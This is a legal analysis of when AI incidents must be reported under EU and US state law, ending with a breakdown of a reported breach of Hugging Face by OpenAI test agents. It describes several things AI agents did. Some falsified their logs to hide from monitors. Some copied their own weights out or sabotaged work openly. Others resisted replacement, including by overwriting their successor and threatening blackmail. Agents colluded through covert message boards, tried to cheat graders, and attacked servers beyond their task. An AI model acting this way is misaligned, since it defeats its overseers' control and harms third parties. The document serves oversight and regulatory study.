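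The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that link or a reasonable likelihood of it, and by 21 March at the latest if the 15 days run from the manager's discovery. If many of the rejected applicants live in France and Portugal, the event may be a widespread infringement, and the deadline would move to 8 March. The vendor's engineers should not change the agent or its log until they have told the authority. The European Commission lists modifying log files among the changes that can interfere with an investigation.

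In both versions, the false log entries affect when a report would be due, but not whether the vendor has to make one. If the agent had skipped the same CVs and logged that accurately, the vendor would still owe a report in March and none in the early case. The deadline runs from when somebody becomes aware of the serious incident, so the longer the false entries hide it, the later the report is due.

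The harm alone would not be enough either. If the agent had skipped 300 CVs at random, the same number of people would have lost their chance, but the event would probably not fit any of the four points unless it involved discrimination or another breach of fundamental-rights law.

### The law in October 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

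The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider could read it as binding now, since Annex III already shows which uses the legislature means to cover.

It is hard to argue that the reporting duty in Article 73 already applies. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the postponed part of the Act. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes draft guidelines in which the Commission treats Article 6 as postponed. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), so that the Act, including the reporting duty but not the prohibited practices, applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly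 afterwards. Neither text states outright that Article 73 is delayed, but together they mean that a hiring agent on sale today carries no binding duty to report.

The exemption could last well beyond 2027 because, according to a recital, it covers every later copy of the same type and model while the design stays unchanged. If the Irish vendor had sold its first copy in November 2027, the 300 rejections would not have been reportable unless the vendor had significantly changed the design since. Vendors often update AI software, so they and the authorities are likely to disagree about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

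The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft that month. Several of the draft's lists end in empty brackets, and its passage on machinery predates the Omnibus. A provider should check for a final version before relying on the "large scale" condition, which is the part most likely to decide a real case.

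The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. It gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for certain systems, mainly those that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert, this applies from 2 August 2026. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems of these kinds report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's country.

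Article 75(1a) applies Article 73(2) to (9) to reports to the AI Office, including the standard for causation, the deadlines, the option of an incomplete first report and the duty to investigate. It does not change the definition in Article 3(49), so a near miss is not reportable to either the AI Office or a national authority. Because the Irish vendor licensed its model, it would report the 300 rejections to a national authority, but a company that had trained the model itself would report them to the AI Office. The AI Office can fine such a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, while each member state sets the penalties for other providers.

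## Deciding whether an event is reportable under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

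This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. The duty is also not limited to a list of sensitive uses, so if the model that falsified its log is capable enough to be in the category, its developer has to examine the event further than it did under Article 73.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not list the contents of a report. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies both.

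### A duty about models and a definition about systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, while Article 55 applies to companies that provide models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a chat window or tools that let an agent run commands.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) makes model providers' reporting deadlines depend on whether "the involvement of their model" led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The system that caused the harm can therefore belong to someone else. Suppose the Irish vendor's hiring agent had rejected its 300 applicants in autumn 2026. The vendor would not have to report this, because the rules on high-risk systems would not yet apply. The company that trained the underlying model might have to, if the model is in the systemic-risk category and the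 rejections infringed fundamental-rights obligations.

The mismatch rarely excludes an agent, since a model that can run commands is already part of a system. It matters more for theft, because when an intruder copies a model's weights onto a drive, it is hard to identify an AI system that malfunctioned.

### How signatories find, record and report incidents

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter accept Commitment 9, which has four measures.

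Under Measure 9.1, signatories consider methods of finding incidents such as user feedback, bug bounties, and checks of software repositories and known malware. They also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They make it easier for customers and users to report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities. The developer of the hiring agent's model would probably depend on such a channel, because it cannot see whom the retailer rejects.

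Measure 9.2 lists nine items to record and report. The first seven go into the initial report:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that describes its involvement
- the company's response
- any action that the company recommends to the authorities

The other two are a root cause analysis, which includes any circumvention of safeguards, and any related patterns found through monitoring. A company that lacks some of the information notes the gap in its report. The Commission provides a reporting template. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this to data-breach notification, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions.

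Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines, "save in exceptional circumstances":

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

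The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It must report even if it only suspects that a causal link is reasonably likely. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to address the related systemic risks. The company can cover similar incidents from the same reporting period in one report.

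Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep the documentation for at least five years.

### The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches

Three of the four rows repeat the harms in Article 3(49). The five-day row instead covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

The Code expressly counts a model's exfiltration of itself as a serious breach. Its glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The glossary also defines "including" as introducing "the minimum required by the term referred to", so a company whose model copied its own weights cannot easily argue that the breach was too minor to be serious.

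Another glossary rule supports the opposite conclusion. Where the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. Article 3 defines "serious incident" by four harms, and copying weights is not among them. Nor is it obviously damage to property, because the original weights still work. On this narrow reading, a breach is reportable only if it also leads to a listed harm, and the five-day row only shortens the deadline. The row would still have some use, since a report on an attack that ruined another company's servers, for example, would be due in five days instead of fifteen.

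The broad reading treats the breach itself as reportable. The Code lists a breach alongside death and damage to infrastructure as a result that a model can bring about. A recital also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under the narrow reading, the mention of self-exfiltration would have almost no effect, because a model that has just copied itself has usually not hurt anyone yet.

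The broad reading is probably what the drafters intended, but the narrow one would be easier to defend in court, because a voluntary code cannot expand the harms the Act covers. A signatory with five days to decide would be safer if it reported the event.

If the broad reading is right, the category is partly a behavior trigger. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later. The company has to report this even though nobody has suffered a listed harm. It might have to report even if a firewall had stopped the transfer, because the definition covers access as well as transfer. But a model that tried and failed to open the storage would not meet the definition, even if the attempt was clearly deliberate. Theft by a human outsider would meet it. The category depends on what happened to the weights, so it covers misaligned behavior only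 when that behavior gets past the company's security.

The falsified log is probably not a "serious cybersecurity breach", because the agent took no weights and worked only on servers it had permission to use. The Code does not define the term, so someone could argue that tampering with a security log qualifies, but the agent's authorized access makes that argument weak.

### Near misses and signs of misaligned behavior

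The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Near misses and misaligned behavior appear in several other places, with different consequences:

| Place in the Code | What it covers | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Near misses likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable | Reassess its safety framework |
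| Measure 2.1 | Information about near misses | Consider it when identifying risks |
| Measure 7.6 | Near misses involving the model or a similar one | Update its model report, which goes to the AI Office |
| Measure 9.2, item 8 | Circumvention of safeguards that contributed to a serious incident | Record and report it with that incident |
| Measure 9.2, item 9 | Near-miss data connected to a serious incident | Record and report it with that incident |
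| Measure 3.5 | Reasoning that the model keeps hidden from users | Consider monitoring it, as one example of a method |
| Appendix 1.3 | Misalignment with human intent, evading oversight, power-seeking, collusion between models | Consider them as possible sources of risk |
| Appendix 1.4 | Loss of control, including through deception or misalignment | Identify and analyze the risk for every model |
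| Appendix 3.2 | Deception during evaluations, such as deliberate underperformance | Minimize the risk of it when testing |
| Appendix 4.4 | Self-exfiltration or sabotage by a model | Put security measures in place |

None of these provisions requires a company to report a near miss as an incident. Commitment 9 requires near-miss data only when a serious incident has happened, and the company can submit that data after the initial report.

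The case for a duty to record near misses is stronger. Measure 2.1 refers to information about near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", which suggests that companies collect it. A recital adds that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident, so companies need to track it beforehand. But recitals explain duties and do not create them, and no measure requires companies to log every near miss.

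The model report is the only route by which a harmless event alone could reach the AI Office. A company updates this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Measure 7.6 gives near misses as an example of such grounds and, unlike Measure 1.3, does not require that they be likely to indicate unacceptable risk. Read literally, it requires an update after any near miss. A company would argue that a trivial near miss does not undermine its safety case, but the developer of the log-falsifying model would have difficulty arguing this if it had told the AI Office that its monitoring would catch such conduct. The company would have to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update.

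### What binds signatories and other providers

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Other signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

Article 55 still binds a provider that has not signed the Code, but the provider may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. It also has a good argument that self-exfiltration without a listed harm is not reportable, because the five-day category that would cover it exists only in the Code.

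According to the Code's statement of objectives, a signatory's adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that it complies with the Act. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically breach Article 55, because the Code is voluntary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the reporting duty in the first year it applied. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers under Article 91 and, if the information is insufficient, to evaluate a model under Article 92. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers. Its public complaints tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so if an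 agent attacks a website owner's server, the owner cannot use it to complain that the developer failed to report the attack.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. One set concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported the same month that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*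 (2026). Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible.

An exemption whose scope is disputed could remove many incidents from the reporting duty. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's testing incidents. A Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

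The Code somewhat supports the Commission's position, because Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the Code cannot override an exemption in the Act. The official's position would also weaken early warning, because the reporting duty would not apply if an unreleased model deceived its developer and the effects stayed inside the laboratory.

### Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made

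On 23 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it about the Hugging Face breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The article describes only one of the two models involved as pre-release, so the testing exemption might not cover the other. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

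Commission officials said that Anthropic, too, had informed them before disclosing that its models had broken into three companies' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both did so "bilaterally", which does not establish whether Anthropic filed a formal report at that stage.

OpenAI did not formally report every episode. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), a Commission spokesperson confirms that the company had filed no report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents allegedly targeted in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv adds that OpenAI had also not reported its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, and suggests that the company may be interpreting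 "serious incident" narrowly.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives the impression that OpenAI reported the wiki episode, because its story about the wiki quotes a Commission spokesman confirming an incident report from OpenAI. But the quotation does not name the incident, and the spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, so he may have meant the report about Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is later and more specific, so it is more likely to be right.

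In November Virkkunen told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Under the Code, the reporting deadline starts to run only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so it has not started for a company that does not yet know this.

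## Deciding whether an event is reportable in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident", and they share a definition with four categories. Only the category for a model that deceives its developer can apply before any harm, and an event must meet all six of its elements. Neither of the EU's reporting duties clearly covers such deception when it causes no listed harm.

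### The four categories

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces California's enacted definition, section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code:

| Category | Enacted words | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Model weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | A death or bodily injury |
| (2) Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
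| (3) Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | A death or bodily injury |
| (4) Deception | "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | None, but the conduct must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The same categories appear in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, a bill text of the amended RAISE Act, and in the Illinois definition set out in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer can therefore classify an event once for all three states, although their courts could interpret the words differently. Short summaries are less reliable than the text for this purpose. For example, the opening summary of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists unauthorized transfer of weights without the injury condition, which appears only further down.

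An incident involving model weights or loss of control is reportable if it causes even one minor bodily injury. If an intruder copies a model's weights and keeps them for a year without hurting anyone, the developer doesn't have to report it. The developer also doesn't have to report a model that openly copies its own weights to an outside server if nobody is hurt, though a signatory of the EU's code of practice would probably have to report that within five days.

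The catastrophe category depends on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the thresholds in the table. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
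- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm the model did not materially contribute to.

These limits leave out some very large losses. If an unsupervised agent attacks a bank's computers and causes $900 million in damage, the catastrophe category does not apply. Two unrelated attacks that cost $600 million each do not qualify either, because no single incident exceeds the threshold. A risk of more than 50 deaths has hardly materialized when three people are injured, although a regulator could argue that a smaller harm also counts if it comes from conduct that might have killed hundreds.

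### The six elements of the deception clause

Each row below changes one fact about an event that otherwise meets the clause:

| Element | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train falsifies its log | A model that took 10^25 operations does the same |
| Deceptive techniques | An agent writes false entries in its log | An agent tells an engineer that it will not stop, and carries on |
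| Against the frontier developer | An agent misleads engineers at the company that trained it | An agent misleads a retailer that uses it |
| To subvert controls or monitoring | An agent hides its commands from the program that records them | An agent claims to have read 40 files when it read 10 |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The agent is doing real maintenance work overnight | Researchers leave the recording program unprotected to see whether the agent will disable it |
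| Showing materially increased catastrophic risk | An agent able to attack power grids hides its network traffic from the team that restricts it | An agent with no network access and nothing of value within reach hides its commands |

The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past this threshold. It is less clear when the model becomes a frontier model, because the definition refers to one that "was trained" with that much computing power. A developer could argue that a model that deceives it 60% of the way through training does not qualify yet. The better reading includes such a model, since the statute also refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

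A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses enough computing power itself to meet the threshold. If the Irish vendor's hiring agent falsified its log and deceived only the vendor, the vendor would have no duty to report, and the agent would not have deceived the company that trained the underlying model. Under California's reporting section, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

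The words "to subvert" describe the purpose of the deception, so they probably cover a failed attempt. On that reading, the event would still fall under the clause even though the engineer found the falsified log the next morning. Lying about what work was done is harder to classify. A false claim to have read 40 files is deceptive, but it concerns the task rather than the developer's supervision. If the developer used such claims to decide whether the agent could work unsupervised, the same lie might subvert the developer's monitoring.

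### The evaluation exception

The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose researchers are measuring how well a model finds security flaws, and it falsifies the log of its actions. They did not design the test to elicit falsification, so the exception should not apply. It also should not apply to an ordinary training run, which is not an evaluation.

The phrase "this behavior" could still cause disputes. In a test of whether a model lies about its abilities, the model might instead disable the monitor and hide what it did. A developer could argue that the test covered deception in general, while a regulator could argue that it wasn't designed to elicit tampering. The developer's best evidence would be a written statement of the test's purpose, dated before the test began. The statute also doesn't define the "context" of an evaluation, so it is unclear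 whether the exception still applies once a model in a deception test acts on real systems outside the test.

Legislators had evidence mainly from tests when they considered the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes four cases of apparent evasion or misconduct, all in research settings:

- GPT-4 told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it was a visually impaired human, so that the worker would help it past a test meant to block bots.
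- A model due for replacement put its own code where the new version was to go.
- Models that were losing at chess hacked the opposing program.
- Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.

None of these is clearly reportable under the clause. The TaskRabbit worker was not the developer, and blackmail is a threat rather than a deceptive technique. The exception would also apply where researchers built the scenario to provoke deception. The exception reasonably spares companies from filing a report after every successful deception test, but it means the clause depends on companies noticing the same conduct in ordinary work.

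### Materially increased catastrophic risk

The risk element is the hardest to apply because the statute specifies no probability. Suppose a developer thought a model had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe this year, then raised its estimate to one in 100,000 after finding the falsified log. A tenfold increase sounds material, but the risk is still tiny, and the developer could argue that it never became a "material risk". The law does not settle whether materiality depends on the size of the increase or on the resulting level of risk.

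The word "demonstrates" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the deception itself must have raised the risk, for example by leaving a dangerous activity unmonitored, or only that the deception must reveal a higher risk than the developer had assumed. The second, broader reading fits the word better, since "demonstrates" ordinarily means "shows" rather than "causes". But a developer could argue for the narrower reading, because "in a manner that" ties the risk to how the model carried out this particular deception.

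The choice of reading affects whether a company must report the model that switched off its recording program while tidying old code. If it is a frontier model, the event probably meets the first five elements. It almost certainly fails the risk element on the narrower reading, because the model had nothing dangerous to do while unobserved. On the broader reading, the answer depends on where else the company uses the model. If the same recording program also supervises copies that can attack computer networks, the company has learned that a safeguard against a serious risk may not work, and it should probably report the event. It probably doesn't have to if the model only maintains code on isolated servers.

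### Conduct outside the deception clause

The clause covers a model that deceives users or third parties only if it also deceives its developer. For example, an agent might trick a water company employee into giving it a password, then accurately log the conversation. The developer can read exactly what happened, so the agent has not deceived it. If the agent deletes the conversation to hide it from the developer's monitors, the event could qualify.

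The clause also does not cover open disobedience, because a model that announces it will ignore a shutdown command, and then ignores it, is not deceiving anyone. The developer may have lost control of the model, but the loss-of-control category applies only after a death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues count it as an emergency when a developer cannot confirm that it can shut a model down, but none of the three state laws requires a report on that basis alone.

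Sabotage without concealment also does not have to be reported. Suppose an agent deletes the data that a safety team needs to test the next model and leaves an accurate record of the deletion. The agent has damaged the developer's controls but used no deceptive technique. Treating concealment as more serious makes some sense, because a developer can respond to misconduct that it can see. But the authority cannot see it, and a company could have several episodes of open sabotage without having to report any of them.

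### How California narrowed the definition in 2025

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had summarized an earlier text of SB 53, as amended on 8 July 2025, for a hearing that month. By the version of 5 September, the definition had its final form:

| | July text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights | Reportable without harm | Only if a death or bodily injury results |
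| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | No risk condition | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only frontier models |
| People harmed in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events counted together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

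*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition for both weight theft and loss of control to the late amendments. That is right for weight theft, but the July text already required harm for loss of control, and the later change removed damage to money and property from the harms that count. The lower casualty number, by contrast, brought more events within the definition of a catastrophe.

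The risk condition added to the deception clause may have been the most important change. Under the July text, the company would have had to report the falsified log without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A company would also have had to report a theft of weights even if the thief had not yet used them.

In its September analysis, the committee says the changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". One of the changes it lists limits some incident categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", but the committee gives no specific argument for requiring injury after a theft of model weights. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. In a letter the committee quotes, three trade associations objected that fines of $1 million were excessive for paperwork errors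 and that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. These objections to penalties and deadlines do not explain why a theft should become reportable only after somebody is hurt.

The September amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. An outside tester who sees a model deceive its developer therefore has less protection than an employee in a safety role who sees the same thing.

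### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The reporting rules differ more than the definition does:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
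| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

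Suppose a developer finds a qualifying deception at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 and immediately has enough facts to believe that it qualifies. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California by 16 March. In practice, developers will usually work to the shorter deadline. However, New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it may not cover an unreleased model that runs entirely elsewhere.

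California's law does not specify whether "discovering" an incident means finding the facts or concluding that they meet the definition. New York's text refers to a determination or a reasonable belief, so a cautious company would count the deadline from whichever comes first. In either state, a developer may amend its report if it learns more later. But the initial report must explain why the event qualifies, so when the event is a deception, the company has to take a position on catastrophic risk within days.

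The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. The Assembly committee gave an example of when a company would notify law enforcement: the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. But if nobody has released the weapon and the model has not deceived its developer, the discovery fits none of the four categories, however imminent the danger. The 24-hour deadline can start before anyone suffers harm only under the deception clause.

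New York's law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but that is true of only some of its duties. In California and New York, the penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, those above that revenue threshold, so a company with $400 million in revenue has a duty to report but faces no fine under these provisions. For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

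Developers should plan to report incidents in Illinois from 1 January 2027. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as delaying incident reports until 1 January 2028, but the firm's own list of key points gives that date only for safety frameworks and independent audits, as does Morrison Foerster.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials can still share the reports with other parts of government, but the public gets only anonymized, aggregated information. Morrison Foerster describes a similar annual summary in Illinois but mentions no public-records exemption for incident reports, so a company should check the Illinois Act before including sensitive details in a report. Members of the public can submit reports in all three states, but officials in California and New York are required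 to review only developers' reports and don't have to review the public's.

A federal rule could replace separate state filings. Each state can designate a federal standard whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that standard instead. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

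### Developments since October 2026

None of the three states appears to have amended the definition by 18 November 2026. The 3 April version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) still has a start date of 1 January 2027. New York has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review.

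On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The recommendations are not law, and the announcement's summary does not specify whether California would remove the injury condition for stolen weights or the risk condition for deception. Eight days earlier, Singer, Bateman and colleagues had argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

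SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. This annual review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to consider any change to the deception clause separately.

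## Classifying documented episodes under the rules

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the hardest documented case to classify under these definitions. What was publicly known about it changed between July and late August, and its classification under the deception clause changes accordingly. Five other episodes are simpler to classify. For all six, "the deception clause" means California's, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027.

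### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into an assigned program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and could install software only through an internal package service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research prototype and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

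Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one noticed that it could create folders in the package service and that other agents could read the folder names. By 13 July about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

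Within hours of setting it up, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check the record of their actions and fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

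The agents got in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws in the platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a human, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried.

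### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on 13 July, and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network led its security staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out what happened next: OpenAI learned that it was responsible because Hugging Face had already cancelled them. (OpenAI's technical report puts the number already cancelled at two.)

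There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission during training. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages through the package service, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The service crashed under the agents' activity on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

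The public learned all this in stages. It found out about the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). California held a hearing on the breach five days later.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent had broken into its systems |
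| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible and had escaped a sandbox during a hacking test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The prototype was never intended for release, and agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Agents had communicated through message boards, starting in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen some of this activity before the breach |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | Agents had falsified parts of their activity records |

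### The deception clause on the facts known in July

The breach injured nobody, so the three categories of critical safety incident that require harm do not apply. That leaves the deception clause. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the clause covered the breach, using only what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published by then, and concluded that it was unclear.

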